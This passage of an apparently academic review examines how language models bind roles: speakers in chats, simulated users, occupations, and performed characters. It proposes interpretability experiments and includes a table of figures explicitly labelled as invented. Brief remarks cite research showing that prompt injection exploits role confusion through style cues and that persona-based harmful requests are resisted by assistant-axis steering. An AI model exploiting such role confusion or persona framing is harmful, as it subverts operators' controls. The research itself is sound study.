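|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's emotion in assistant turns, user's emotion in user turns | Different | Similar | Highly similar |
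| Assistant's emotion in user turns, user's emotion in assistant turns | Different | Similar | Highly similar |
| A speaker's emotion in their own turns and in the other's turns | Similar | Different | Nearly at right angles |

The results clearly favour relative codes, which, like the words "I" and "you", refer to different people depending on who is speaking. The codes are not specific to chats with an assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues obtained much the same vectors when they replaced the two labels with generic names or presented the dialogue as a story.

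This is good evidence for a role variable, because the same code applies to different fillers. It is less clear what the variable for the other speaker represents. Sofroniew and colleagues found that it also seems to include how the present speaker might react, so a vector for the other person's anger may partly represent the present speaker's attempt to calm them down. Each dialogue had only two speakers, so it is unknown how the model would separate two "other" people.

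Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found a similar pattern for facts about third parties. In scripted conversations, a user and an assistant took turns describing characters, each with one of 15 traits, such as "patient" or "ambitious". Bogdan and Lindsey trained a group of linear classifiers on Qwen3-32B's activations at each full stop to read the traits of all the characters described so far, and allowed the classifiers to specialize. One specialized in the character under discussion and another in the previous character. A third read the traits of earlier characters described by the current speaker, so it picked out the user's characters in user turns and the assistant's in assistant turns. None specialized in either the user or the assistant across both speakers' turns. The results were the same when the two speakers described themselves.

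The speakers always alternated, however, so the current speaker's characters were also the ones described two or four turns earlier. When the user described every character, no classifier specialized in this way, which suggests that the change of speaker matters. But the classifier might have learned "every other turn" instead of "same speaker". Conversations in which one speaker sometimes describes two characters in a row would distinguish these explanations. The model also may not use this information. In separate experiments with lists of characters, Bogdan and Lindsey found that the model did not use the code for the previous character to answer direct questions, although a classifier could read the answer from it.

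These relative codes cannot explain the self-index. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the writer of a message is always the present speaker, whether the message's role is User or Assistant. A purely relative code would therefore be the same for both roles, and the offset would be zero.

A model might need both kinds of mark. Suppose a user asks, "Which of us sounded annoyed earlier, you or me?" The model could find an earlier message in which the present speaker (whoever wrote that message) is annoyed, then use the mark of the source to work out whether that speaker was the user or the model. Neither mark would be enough alone, just as neither identifiers nor role variables alone could show who thanked whom in two thanking events. So far, the evidence for the two marks comes from different models.

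### Performing the user's role

A model can also play the user. Developers often test chatbots on users simulated by another model, but these simulated users tend to be more cooperative and more persistent than real ones. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in activation space that would correct this. They had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on each of 720 real dialogues, once from the user's perspective and once from the assistant's. For each dialogue, they subtracted the activation at the first token of the assistant's reflection from the activation at the first token of the user's, then averaged the differences over all dialogues. Both reflections concern the same dialogue, so its topic should cancel out.

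Adding this vector made the model write more like a user. An AI judge rated its requests from 1 to 5 for brevity, casual phrasing and how gradually they gave information. At the layer where steering worked best, the average rating rose from 1.51 to 3.76, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 1.05. Given the goal of assembling furniture, the model wrote a short request for help when steered towards the user and a long list of instructions when steered towards the assistant.

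The vector also made the model more likely to predict that a user would give up on a conversation. The model did so before the final turn in 67 percent of dialogues, up from 48 percent without the vector, but it rarely picked the turn at which the real user had stopped (at most 5.9 percent of the time).

The user-role vector seems to represent a typical user. It has a small negative similarity to most traits associated with assistants, such as being cooperative or accommodating. In longer simulations, steering made the model exaggerate the behaviour it had been told to imitate, and Jeong and colleagues warn that this can obscure differences between individual users. This makes the vector a poor candidate for keeping track of who said what.

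It is also unclear whether this vector is related to the self-index. The vector changes what the model writes next, while the self-index marks text already in the conversation. If they shared a direction, adding the user-role vector to one of the model's earlier messages should make the model attribute that message to the user.

### Labelling a text or binding a fact to a speaker

Deciding which of three sources a message came from is a classification task, and a model can use evidence besides the header. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer who is speaking from the style of a text as well as from its role tags. The experiments on small networks suggest that predictable fillers encourage a network to rely on association. If so, this finding is unsurprising, since the assistant's style usually indicates its role.

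Li and colleagues' experiment uses the same text in every role, so style can't serve as a cue. The models that recognize their own messages must therefore carry the role assignment from the prompt to a later question, which is binding in a minimal sense. But the question is always about the message just before it, so the model can find that message by its position and then only has to read its label. It never has to choose between several messages by their content.

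Binding is harder to avoid when several people use the same assistant. The template gives all of them the role "user", so the model needs some other way to tell them apart. *Voices as Handles* (Xu, Zheng and Harwath, 2026) introduces a test of this called SpeakerBind, in which 2 to 10 people talk to one assistant in separate sessions. Several of them discuss the same subject but report different facts, so a question such as "What hobbies did I practice?" has a different answer for each person. To answer it, the model has to collect facts from several of that person's sessions.

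Dialogue can reveal a lot about its speakers even without labels. Xu and colleagues removed the speaker labels from transcripts of 120 dialogues from six existing datasets and had GPT-5.6-terra estimate the number of participants in each. Its estimate was exactly right about 34 percent of the time and off by at most one 72 percent of the time.

SpeakerBind uses Qwen3.5-9B without changing its weights. Besides text labels, it tests "speaker handles", which are vectors inserted before each statement. A small trained network computes these vectors from a recording of the speaker's voice, in a form that the model can take as input.

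| Information about speakers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Text labels | 71.9% |
| Speaker handles | 70.4% |
| None | 24.2% |
| Handles, with the relevant statements assigned to other speakers | 3.0% |

Without speaker information, the model did no better than guessing among the competing facts, which would give about 29 percent averaged over the three types of question. The last row shows that the handles determine which speaker the model assigns each fact to. The scores in that row are for the original answers, which were no longer correct after the statements switched speakers.

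In this test, a label or handle works like a name and a fact about the speaker works like an attribute, so the task is close to the entity binding that Feng and Steinhardt studied, with "the person who said this" in place of "Alice". The model had not learned to read handles during its own training. The simplest explanation is that it links them to facts the same way it links names, with the small network translating voices into a suitable form. But the benchmark measures only answers, and nobody has looked for binding identifiers or lookbacks in a model doing the task.

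The small network could also learn to tell speakers apart without learning to bind facts to them reliably. Xu and colleagues normally trained it in three stages, from matching voices to more complex reasoning. When they trained it on everything at once, it could still decide whether two recordings came from the same person 91 percent of the time on the hardest set of comparisons. But it correctly answered only 7 percent of the questions that required collecting a person's facts, compared with 53 percent after the staged training.

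The evidence therefore suggests that a model treats the source of a message mainly as a label on the text, supplied by the header, formatting or style, and that it needs binding to connect facts with particular speakers. The distinction between labelling and binding would matter less if the model used the source label for binding. Suppose the user recommends Lima for a conference, the assistant recommends Bangkok, and the user later asks, "Who suggested Lima?" Researchers could test this by swapping the self-index between the two messages while leaving the words and headers unchanged. If the answer changed from "you did" to "I did", the self-index would be part of the binding. If the answer stayed the same, the model would probably be looking up the header or relying on the order of the turns.

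## Social roles: described people and performed characters

A text can describe Ann as a judge or as Ben's doctor, and a system message can tell the model, "You are a judge." All three assign a social role, but they require the model to pair different things. Evidence about one may therefore be weak evidence about the others.

### An office, a relation and a performance

In logical notation, "Ann is a judge" becomes WorksAs(Ann, judge), a predicate with one place for a person and one for an occupation. "Judge" names a social role, but here it is in a position usually occupied by a filler, like "France" in "Alice lives in France". A model that can link people to countries could link them to occupations in the same way, for instance with binding identifiers.

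"Ann is Ben's doctor" is closer to "Ann treated Ben", because the relation has one place for the doctor and another for the patient. "Ben is Ann's doctor" swaps the two people. As with the two thanking events, a tag showing that Ann and Ben belong together would not indicate who treats whom. Marking Ann as a doctor would not be enough if Ben were also Cora's doctor, since Ben would then have the same mark.

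The prompt "You are a judge" may not require the model to pair a performer with a character. If the model writes its whole answer as one character, it has only one performer to keep track of. It could add the same "judge" vector at every token it writes, which would be a general state of the computation rather than a pairing. We can still describe this as performs(model, judge), but the notation does not show that the model computes a pair.

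| Text | What the model has to represent | What goes wrong if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is a judge and Ruth is a nurse | Which occupation belongs to which person | Ann becomes the nurse |
| Ann is Ben's doctor | Which person has which place in the relation | Ben becomes the doctor |
| You are a judge | How a judge would answer | The model answers as an ordinary assistant |

### Propositional probes

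*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) tests whether the identifiers found in earlier work also link people to occupations. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", the method should recover WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist) from the model's activations, without asking the model a question. To do this, it must detect the relevant words and determine which of them belong together.

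Four linear probes detect 60 names, 16 countries, 14 occupations and 41 foods. For each word, the researchers averaged the activations that represent it in Tulu-2-13B. The probe picks the word whose average best matches a new activation, or no word if none matches well enough.

To tell which words belong together, they looked for the *binding subspace*, the set of directions that contain the identifiers. They used texts that place two people in two countries:

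1. They moved the identifiers of the two names to their midpoint, and did the same for the countries. The model could then no longer match names with countries and had to guess.
2. They added a small vector $x$ to the activation at a name and a small vector $y$ to the activation at that person's country.
3. They measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

Changing only the name gives it a tag that no country shares, so the model should still be guessing. The probability should rise only if $x$ and $y$ match, which suggests the approximation

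$F(x, y) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} + x^\top H\, y$

where $F$ is the average probability of the right country. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of $F$, one for each pair of coordinates in $x$ and $y$, and one can compute it without trying every possible pair of vectors. Feng and colleagues then used a singular value decomposition to find the 50 directions with the largest effect.

Swapping the values along these directions between two names should also swap the countries bound to them. This worked in texts about three people, even though the directions came from texts about two. Swapping values along random subspaces never swapped the bindings without also swapping the words themselves. Another method, which learned a subspace by training on swaps, could swap the bindings of the first two people but not those of the second and third.

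The final step assembles the propositions by matching each country, occupation or food in the text with the name whose activation is most similar within the 50 directions. The word's category determines the predicate, so "nurse", an occupation, always produces WorksAs.

### Are occupations bound like countries?

Feng and colleagues tested the method on texts that gave each of two people a country, an occupation and a favourite food. Some texts followed a fixed template, while others were short stories in English or Spanish based on the same facts. The probes did about as well as asking the model a series of questions, as measured by overlap with the true propositions. For the Spanish stories, the probes got all six propositions right less often than questioning did, possibly because the food probe transferred poorly.

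This is good evidence that the same directions bind occupations and countries, because the researchers had computed the directions from names and countries alone. Guessing could not explain the result, since even with perfect word probes, assigning each of the six attributes to a person at random would get a whole text right only once in $2^6 = 64$ attempts. However, the causal swaps used only countries, so for occupations the results show that the directions contain the pairing, but not that the model uses it to answer questions about jobs.

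Order of mention might also explain part of the result, as it does for other identifiers. In both "A lives in C. B lives in D." and "A and B live in C and D respectively", the first person lives in the first country mentioned. But Feng and colleagues also examined texts that refer back to people as "the former" and "the latter". These phrases had the same identifiers as the people they referred to, whichever phrase came first, so a person can keep the same identifier when the text mentions them again.

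The probes were also more reliable than the model's answers in some cases. Starting the text with "Always answer the opposite" reduced the accuracy of the answers but not of the probes. The model had apparently linked the right occupation to each person and then answered as instructed.

Stereotypes seem to affect the binding itself. Feng and colleagues wrote texts that stated two people's genders and occupations, then used a probe to check whether the activation at an occupation was more similar to the one at "male" or "female". Both the probe and the model's answers were more accurate when the text matched the stereotype. The bias was much smaller in the probe than in the answers, which suggests that some of it arises when the model links each occupation to a gender and some when it answers.

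Roles create expectations in people too. Baker, Dunham and Jara-Ettinger (2024), in *Roles guide rapid inferences about agent knowledge and behavior*, had people read texts at their own pace and found that the word "mechanic" was enough to make them expect the person to take their car keys but not their phone. Events that violated such expectations surprised readers more, and readers were more likely to misremember them. If language models make similar predictions, a test of binding has to include a second person with a different job. In a story about Ann, a mechanic, and Ruth, a waiter, the word "mechanic" alone makes "keys" likely, but a model has to link the job to Ann to predict that she, rather than Ruth, will take them.

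Propositional probes do not cover relations such as "Ann is Ben's doctor". All three predicates link a person to an attribute, and the similarity measure gives two people the same score in either order. One could test relations by building on the reversals used for thematic roles. This would involve copying activations from "Ben is Ann's doctor" into "Ann is Ben's doctor", asking who treats whom, and comparing the directions that change the answer with those for "Ann treated Ben".

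### Averaging a performance

Researchers study performed roles by having a model answer the same questions as many different characters and averaging its activations for each character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) used 275 characters, from editors and lawyers to ghosts and hive minds. For each character, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answered 240 questions under five system prompts. Another model discarded answers that were not in character. Lu and colleagues then averaged the residual stream over every token of the remaining answers to get a role vector for each character.

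Lu and colleagues applied principal component analysis to these role vectors. In all three models, the direction of greatest variation had characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other. The model's ordinary answers lay almost at the consultants' end. They therefore defined the *Assistant Axis* as the average activation in ordinary answers minus the average of the role vectors.

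Steering along this axis changes how fully a model adopts a role. When told to be a debugger and asked its name, Qwen 3 32B normally identified itself as a language model called Qwen. When steered away from the assistant end of the axis, it identified itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering in this direction often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Steering toward the assistant end made models less likely to comply with harmful requests that came with instructions to play a character suited to the request.

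Some of the assistant character seems to come from what models learn about people before chat training. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the chat version of Gemma 2 27B and used it to steer the base version, which had only learned to predict text. With steering, the base model more often continued "My job is to" by describing the work of therapists and consultants.

The role does not seem to persist on its own from one reply to the next. In simulated conversations, the user's latest message predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10 percent of the variation in how far it had moved from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message, although that message depends on the earlier conversation. Questions about code kept models near the assistant's end, while emotional disclosures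 and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it.

### From individuals to institutions

Qin and colleagues used the same 240 questions with 75 roles at five levels: individuals, groups, organizations, institutions, and nations or international bodies. An overworked nurse is at the individual level, and a constitutional court justice is at the institutional level. To define the *Granularity Axis*, they subtracted the average role vector for the two lowest levels from the average for the two highest. In Qwen3-8B, the first principal component of the role vectors accounted for 52.6 percent of their variance and had a cosine of 0.972 with this axis. In the other three models, the component accounted for 31 to 46 percent of the variance, and the cosine was at least 0.96.

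The five levels fell in the expected order, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because four of them were used to define the axis. When Qin and colleagues shuffled the levels and rebuilt the axis each time, the true ordering was not significantly better than the shuffled ones. The organizations, which they had left out of the definition, fell in the middle, which is better evidence. The axis's close match with the principal component is also evidence, since that component does not depend on the labels.

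The axis reflects more than the words the model chooses in each role. When Qin and colleagues had two models process the same text under every role prompt, the roles kept nearly the same order along the axis. On questions that invited practical personal advice, steering Llama-3.1-8B towards the institutional end raised an AI judge's rating of how large-scale its answers were from 2.00 to 3.17 out of 5. Qwen3-8B's rating rose less, from 2.17 to 2.67. Steering along random directions or the Assistant Axis did not reproduce these shifts.

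The two studies find different main directions of variation among roles, with a cosine of 0.23 between them in Qwen3-8B and 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B. The choice of roles probably explains the difference. Roles in a list that includes ghosts and bards vary most in how much they resemble an assistant, while ordinary jobs and offices vary most in scale. Lu and colleagues also found a direction from individual to collective roles in Qwen and Llama, but only as the second component. The first component therefore reflects which roles the researchers sampled, not a built-in "role" direction.

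Qin and colleagues' data also suggest that reading a role prompt and performing the role involve different directions. At the last token of the role prompt in Qwen3-8B, the roles are already ordered by scale, but along a direction that has a cosine of only 0.16 with the corresponding direction in the answers. The effect of scale is also much weaker once the model is processing an answer. In a version with matched topics, the share of variation that scale explained, after controlling for emotion and formality, fell from 94 percent at the prompt to 4 percent in the shared text. A role vector averaged from answers may therefore work poorly for finding the same role in a text about somebody else.

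### Does a role vector represent its role?

Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, checked more carefully whether such vectors are specific to a role. They studied six occupations in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, including close pairs such as a corporate lawyer and a professor of corporate law. Each model answered the same 90 questions in every role, including 15 about that role's own field. For each question, they subtracted the activations in the model's ordinary answer to cancel out the topic, and they kept only answers that were sufficiently in character.

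They repeated the extraction 30 times for each role. Every vector was closer to the average for its own role than to the average for any other. For the same role, vectors from questions inside and outside its field had an average cosine of 0.79 in Qwen and 0.77 in Llama, compared with 0.37 and 0.55 for different roles. A vector for the lawyer therefore represents more than the subject of law.

The effect on behaviour was much less consistent. An AI judge counted an answer as successful if it was coherent and fully in character. Adding the role vector to Qwen raised the success rate from 9.3 to 32.0 percent, while random vectors of the same size had no clear effect. In a separate test, the judge guessed which of the six roles an answer came from, and was right for 37 percent of the steered answers, compared with 17 percent of the ordinary ones. On questions about the role's own field, however,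 a role prompt had a success rate of 80 percent, compared with 56 percent for the vector.

In Llama, the vector raised success by only 7 points, and only when the model always output its most likely next word. The roles were just as stable in Llama, so a clear representation does not guarantee that adding it changes behaviour. The problem is not specific to roles, since a vector for answering in French produced good French in 77 percent of Qwen's answers but in none of Llama's.

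Over 30-turn conversations, Qwen's adherence to the role declined at about the same rate with the vector as with a prompt. Combining the two gave the strongest adherence at first, but the advantage had disappeared by the end.

Between 36 and 84 percent of each vector's squared length lies along a direction common to all six roles. If two vectors each have 75 percent of their squared length along this direction and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine is 0.75 and the angle between them is about 41 degrees. In Llama, the angles for the two close pairs were 37 and 42 degrees, so their similarity may come largely from the shift that any role produces. The common part also has little effect on behaviour. In Qwen, it raised success by 4.4 points on its own, compared with 16.9 points for the part specific to each role.

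All this fits the idea that a performed role is a state. Activations under a role prompt and under the default prompt have a cosine similarity of 0.98 to 0.99, and the role vector is about a tenth as long as a typical activation. The role vector could be just a small offset on everything the model writes, like the mark on the model's own messages. But each answer in these experiments had only one assigned character, so the model never had to keep two performed roles apart.

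### A judge quotes a nurse

Suppose the system message tells the model to answer as a judge, and the model writes:

The nurse told this court, "I was tired, and I wanted to go home." I accept her account.

When a model playing a judge quotes a nurse, "I" means the nurse inside the quotation and the judge outside it. The model has to write a line that suits a nurse while keeping track of the fact that a judge is reporting it. It could replace the judge's vector with the nurse's for the length of the quotation, or hold both roles at once in separate places, one for the character it is playing and one for the person quoted. It might also mix the two vectors. An equal mixture would bring back the binding problem, because a judge quoting a nurse would have the same representation as a nurse quoting a judge.

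An averaged role vector cannot distinguish these possibilities. If 30 percent of the tokens are in the quotation and the model switches between the vectors $r_{\text{judge}}$ and $r_{\text{nurse}}$, the average over the answer is

$0.7\, r_{\text{judge}} + 0.3\, r_{\text{nurse}}$

The average would be the same if a model had this mixture at every token, or if a nurse's answer were mostly a long quotation from a judge. On the Granularity Axis of Qwen3-8B, individuals average 0.5 and institutions 22.6, so an answer that switched between these values in this proportion would average 16.0. The nearest level is organizations, at 17.3, which includes hospital administrators.

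Research on emotions gives some reason to expect switching. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 represent whichever emotion is relevant at the current token. They do not persistently encode any one character's emotional state, but the model can recover that state by attending to earlier tokens. The judge role could likewise disappear from the activations during the quotation and return afterwards. But the model also has separate emotion vectors for the present speaker and the other speaker. If it had similar vectors for roles, it could represent both roles during the quotation.

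An experiment to decide between these possibilities would need all four combinations of a performed judge or nurse quoting a judge or nurse. The quoted words should be the same every time and suit either speaker, and researchers should supply the text instead of letting the model write it, so that style doesn't reveal the roles. At each token of the quotation, they could then compare how the activation changes when only the performed character changes from nurse to judge with how it changes when only the quoted speaker changes.

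| How the model handles the quotation | Effect of changing the performer | Effect of changing the quoted speaker |
|---|---|---|
| It replaces one role with the other | None | A change |
| It mixes the roles | A change | A change along the same direction |
| It keeps the roles in separate places | A change | A change along a different direction |

If there were two distinct directions, researchers could test whether the model uses them by editing the activations in the quotation along one direction at a time. Editing along the performer direction should change the voice in which the model continues after the quotation, but not its answer to "What is the quoted person's job?" Editing along the quoted-speaker direction should change that answer but not the voice. The researchers would also have to block attention from later tokens to the system message and the words "The nurse told this court",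 because the model could otherwise identify the performer and the quoted speaker from those passages.

The same set-up could show whether the model uses the same mechanism for the people it quotes and the characters it performs. If the judge quotes a nurse and a plumber, the model has to link each to the right words, which is much like linking people to countries. Researchers could swap the two along the 50 directions that Feng and colleagues found. If the model then mixed up who said what but kept writing as the judge, it would be using entity binding for the people it quotes and something else for the character it plays.

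## The argument for one mechanism, premise by premise

If transformers handled every kind of role in the same way, researchers could study them all with one set of methods. The argument for this has four steps:

1. One can describe every thematic, conversational and social role as a role-filler pair.
2. Transformers store and retrieve such pairs by one procedure.
3. This procedure uses the same components for every kind of role.
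4. Methods developed on one kind of role therefore carry over to the others.

### What the role-filler format rules out

Role-filler notation fits almost any fact. For example, "Lima is south of Bogotá" becomes "southern city: Lima, northern city: Bogotá". So the first premise, read as a claim about notation, is true but doesn't support a shared mechanism.

As a claim about vectors, it can be false. Suppose a message recommends either Ana or Ruth for a job, and comes from either the user (U) or the assistant (A). Let $h_{\text{Ana},U}$ be the vector at "Ana" when the user recommends her, and compute

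$D = (h_{\text{Ana},U} - h_{\text{Ana},A}) - (h_{\text{Ruth},U} - h_{\text{Ruth},A})$

If the model adds a mark for the speaker, the mark is the same for both names, so $D$ is zero. A tensor product gives $(f_{\text{Ana}} - f_{\text{Ruth}})(r_U - r_A)^\top$, which is zero only if the two fillers or the two roles have the same vector. If every combination of filler and role has its own vector, $D$ could take any value. Researchers could compute the same quantity for agents and patients, at or after the end of the sentence. If $D$ were close to zero for speakers and large for agents, the two kinds of role would have different formats, even if the same notation suits both.

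One reply is that a common format is useful even if it explains little, because it helps researchers know what to look for. For example, Zhang and McCoy also used their tensor product encoder to build sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature stood for a word in a slot, such as "actor as subject". They measured how often a feature was more active when its word was in that slot than when it was not. The constructed features scored 95 to almost 100 percent across six models, compared with 73 to 98 percent for autoencoders trained without labels. However, autoencoders trained with the same labels scored 97 to almost 100 percent. The improvement therefore came from knowing the roles in advance, not from the tensor product, so the result supports the reply only as advice about method.

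Performed roles may be an exception to the first premise. If an instruction to answer as a judge only puts the model into a general state, calling this a binding adds nothing to the explanation. The premise is safer if it covers only texts in which the model has to keep two voices apart, such as a scene it writes between a judge and a nurse.

### One procedure or a mixture

The best evidence for a single procedure is that retrieval is regular across tasks. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the layer where retrieval begins differs between models but is the same for every task within a model. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* extends the evidence to texts that give several facts about each entity. In one text, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. If we number the people and relations in the order they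 appear, "Berlin" belongs to person 2 and relation 2.

In Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, two to five directions in a middle layer are enough to predict both numbers from the activation at a word like "Berlin". Plotted along the two main directions, the activations form a grid with one cell for each combination of person and relation. Moving the activation at "Berlin" out of its cell makes the model less likely to answer "Berlin". Disturbing these directions lowers accuracy sharply, while disturbing random ones has little or no effect. The model seems to answer a question by identifying the relevant person and relation, then retrieving the word from the corresponding cell.

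The paper's relation numbers follow the order in which a text introduces the relations, so relation 2 could be a home in one text and an employer in another. A similar grid with cells for "event 1, agent" or "message 3, user" would need fixed roles, because "agent" and "user" have to mean the same in every text. All the paper's relations also link an entity to an attribute, so they are not evidence about other kinds of binding.

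The main objection is that models mix positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval. These methods affect one another, so one can't simply describe the model as running three independent procedures. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the lexical signal is stronger when it points to a group near the one indicated by position, and weaker when it points to one near the group indicated by the reflexive pointer.

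The mixture itself could still be common to all kinds of role. Researchers could test this by fitting Gur-Arieh and colleagues' formula to questions about who said what, then using the same weights to predict answers about who thanked whom in lists of the same length. Accurate predictions would support the second premise much better than the observation that both tasks use attention to fetch earlier information, because attention is the only way that information can reach the final token in a transformer.

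### General hardware and shared components

This is also the main difficulty for the third premise. Attention is general-purpose, so two tasks can use the same steps without using the same heads or directions. Li and Webb trained three modified transformers on their repeated-word task: one with separate parameters for each position, one with the same matrix for queries, keys and values, and one with a small network in place of the dot product in attention. Swapping the role variable changed the answer 100 percent of the time in the first two and about 90 percent in the third. Li and Webb conclude that varied training data, not architecture, is the main cause of such mechanisms. If networks with different architectures can learn the same solution independently, a single network might also learn it twice, once for sentences and once for conversations.

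The best evidence for shared components is transfer between tasks. Feng and Steinhardt's identifiers from texts about food also worked for texts about capitals, and the directions that Feng and colleagues computed from countries also linked people to occupations. The second result extends to social roles, but only for people described in a text.

Against this, Aljaafari and colleagues report little overlap between the circuits for different thematic roles. But overlap between circuits is a poor measure of sharing. The same paper compares circuits for the same role in different models, and the highest overlap it finds there is 0.51, between Pythia-1B and LLaMA-1B, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. These networks were trained separately and have no components in common, so the score only counts components with the same layer and head numbers. This makes overlap within one network hard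 to interpret.

Low overlap could also occur if different heads read from a shared store. Li and colleagues found that editing the same few directions affects both a model's answers about who wrote a message and its moves in a number game. By analogy, a model could use different heads to read the same directions when it answers questions about agents and questions about speakers. A test of the third premise therefore has to examine directions and heads separately.

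### Recipes and fitted tools

The last premise is ambiguous because "method" can mean a general procedure or a tool fitted to one kind of role. Writing reversed sentences and exchanging activations between them is a procedure, and it can work whatever mechanism the network uses. A trained probe or a steering vector is a fitted tool, and there is no reason to expect it to work on another kind of role unless the two kinds share something. Researchers can therefore use the same procedures for every kind of role even if the second and third premises are false.

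A fitted tool can also fail when the mechanism is shared. *Cell-Based Representation* found that the grids from different subject areas are related by translation, meaning that one is roughly a copy of the other shifted by a constant vector $t$. A probe fitted to one grid could put its boundaries in the wrong places on the other. An edit that moves an activation from cell $g'$ to cell $g$ would still work, because the shift cancels:

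$(g + t) - (g' + t) = g - g'$

A probe for agents that fails on speakers is therefore weak evidence against a shared mechanism. Transferring edits is a better test.

### A test of transfer between kinds

No published experiment appears to have transferred such edits between thematic, conversational and social roles. The closest precedent is in syntax. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, studied sentences in which a phrase is separated from the place where it is understood. (Linguists call this phrase a filler, a term unrelated to role-filler binding.) "I know who the man liked" is complete because "who" is understood as the object of "liked", but "I know that the man liked" still needs an object, such as "him".

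In Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, they searched for a direction where swapping the values of two such sentences would also swap their predicted endings. They then applied the direction to other constructions, such as "It was the boy that the man liked". The direction affected these much more than it affected two control tasks, one of which had the same endings but no displaced phrase. Transfer was stronger when the displaced phrases were both people or both things, although the usual grammatical account does not include this difference. A test across kinds of role should therefore use the same fillers throughout. Otherwise, a failure to transfer might only reflect a change of fillers, such as from people to cities.

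The following texts meet this condition, since the answer is always Ana or Ruth:

| Kind of role | Text | Reversed text | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thematic | It was Ana that thanked Ruth | It was Ana that Ruth thanked | Who gave thanks? |
| Conversational | The user recommends Ana for a job, then the assistant recommends Ruth | Same messages with their headers exchanged | Whom did the user recommend? |
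| Social | Ana is the judge and Ruth is the nurse | Ana is the nurse and Ruth is the judge | Who is the judge? |

Ana comes first in every text, so the order of the names doesn't reveal the answer. In the social texts, the order of the occupations does. Half of those pairs should therefore keep the occupations in order and exchange the names instead. The test would have five steps:

1. Exchange whole activations between each text and its reversed version, from the start of the text to just before the question, matching them word by word. If this does not change the answers, the test can't be interpreted. Dawlah and colleagues recommend a check of this kind because their own editing method failed its strength test.
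2. For each kind of role, find the directions along which the two versions differ. One option is Li and colleagues' recipe of eight directions per layer.
3. Refit the directions on resampled texts to see whether they are stable. Dawlah and colleagues required an average cosine of at least 0.8 with the original direction, and one of their two fitting methods reached only 0.58 to 0.68 at the last token of the sentence.
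4. Apply the directions from each kind to all three kinds. If the columns of $B_i$ are the directions from kind $i$, the edit is $x' = x + B_i B_i^\top (y - x)$, where $x$ and $y$ are the activations at the same word in a text of the kind under test and in its reversed version.
5. Ask about both people, and count a swap only if both answers change. An edit that merely made Ruth more prominent would produce "Ruth" as the answer to both "Who gave thanks?" and "Who received thanks?"

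Random directions are a necessary but lenient control. Qwen3.6-27B has 5,120 entries in each activation vector, so eight random directions contain on average only $8/5120$, or 0.16 percent, of the squared length of any difference between two texts' activations, which makes them easy to outperform. A stricter control would use directions from an unrelated change, such as present to past tense. The test should also include several random draws, because random edits changed the rate of "you" by up to 15 percentage points in Li and colleagues' experiments.

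### Three invented results

The figures in this table are invented. They give the percentage of texts in which the edit swaps both answers.

| Invented result | Directions learned from | Tested on thanking | Tested on speakers | Tested on occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sharing | Thanking | 90 | 84 | 86 |
| | Speakers | 82 | 88 | 80 |
| | Occupations | 87 | 81 | 92 |
| Partial sharing | Thanking | 90 | 10 | 70 |
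| | Speakers | 9 | 88 | 11 |
| | Occupations | 66 | 12 | 92 |
| No sharing | Thanking | 90 | 8 | 9 |
| | Speakers | 6 | 88 | 8 |
| | Occupations | 8 | 7 | 92 |
| Controls, same in all three cases | Random directions | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| | Change of tense | 7 | 9 | 8 |

To compare the columns, let $E_{ij}$ be the effect on kind $j$ of directions learned from kind $i$, and let $C_j$ be the effect of the stronger control. The transfer score is

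$T_{ij} = \dfrac{E_{ij} - C_j}{E_{jj} - C_j}$

which is 1 if the borrowed directions work as well as the kind's own, and 0 if they do no better than the control. With full sharing, the score from thanking to speakers is $(84-9)/(88-9) = 0.95$. With partial sharing, it is 0.01 from thanking to speakers but $(70-8)/(92-8) = 0.74$ from thanking to occupations. The model in that example would have one set of directions for people described in the text and another for speakers. With no sharing, every score between different kinds is close to zero.

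Partial sharing could also appear as a swap rate of about 45 percent everywhere off the diagonal. The edit might work completely in half the texts, for instance those in which the model relies on position, or it might have half its full effect in every text and only sometimes change the answer. Checking the answer probabilities for each text would show which.

The table might not be symmetrical either. If occupations used all the directions that thanking uses and some others, directions learned from occupations would work fully on thanking, but the reverse transfer would be incomplete. Boguraev and colleagues found a different kind of asymmetry, in which common constructions tended to transfer to rare ones. They suggest that rare constructions rely on mechanisms the model learned from common ones. The same reasoning would predict strong transfer from thematic roles, which occur in almost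 every sentence, to speakers in a chat template.

Even if a table showed no transfer, the model might still use the same heads to retrieve agents and speakers while storing them along different directions. Editing the stored directions would not reveal this.

### Ablation, load and training

Selective ablation could. Researchers would disable the heads that matter most for questions about thanking and measure the damage to questions about speakers and occupations. Some damage is likely whichever heads they disable, so they need to subtract the damage to a control task. Dawlah and colleagues use the measure

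$\Delta = \dfrac{M_0 - M_1}{M_0} - \dfrac{R_0 - R_1}{R_0}$

where $M_0$ and $M_1$ are the model's margin in favour of the right answer about roles before and after the ablation, and $R_0$ and $R_1$ are the corresponding margins on the control task. To take an invented example, if the margin falls from 4 to 2.8 for speakers and from 5 to 4.5 for the control, the losses are 30 and 10 percent, and $\Delta$ is 0.2.

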